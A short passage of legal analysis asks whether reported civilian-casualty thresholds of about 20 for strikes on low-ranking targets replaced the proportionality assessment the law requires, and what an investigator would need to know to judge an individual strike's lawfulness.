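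Reports from several groups of sources agree closely on the numbers for low-ranking targets. The main factual dispute is over how officers used them. If officers needed higher approval for strikes above 20, and someone still weighed the harm and advantage of each strike below it, the arrangement resembled the US cut-off. If officers treated any strike below 20 as approved, the number replaced the assessment that the law requires, and a strike expected to kill 19 people could go ahead against a target of almost no military value.

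Neither a high limit nor a policy that complies with the law on paper is enough to show whether a particular strike was lawful. Israel has not joined the Protocol, but the IDF said in its statement that it accepts the rule against excessive harm. To apply that rule to a strike, an investigator would need to know what advantage the commander anticipated, how many civilians the commander expected to harm, and what information was available at the time.
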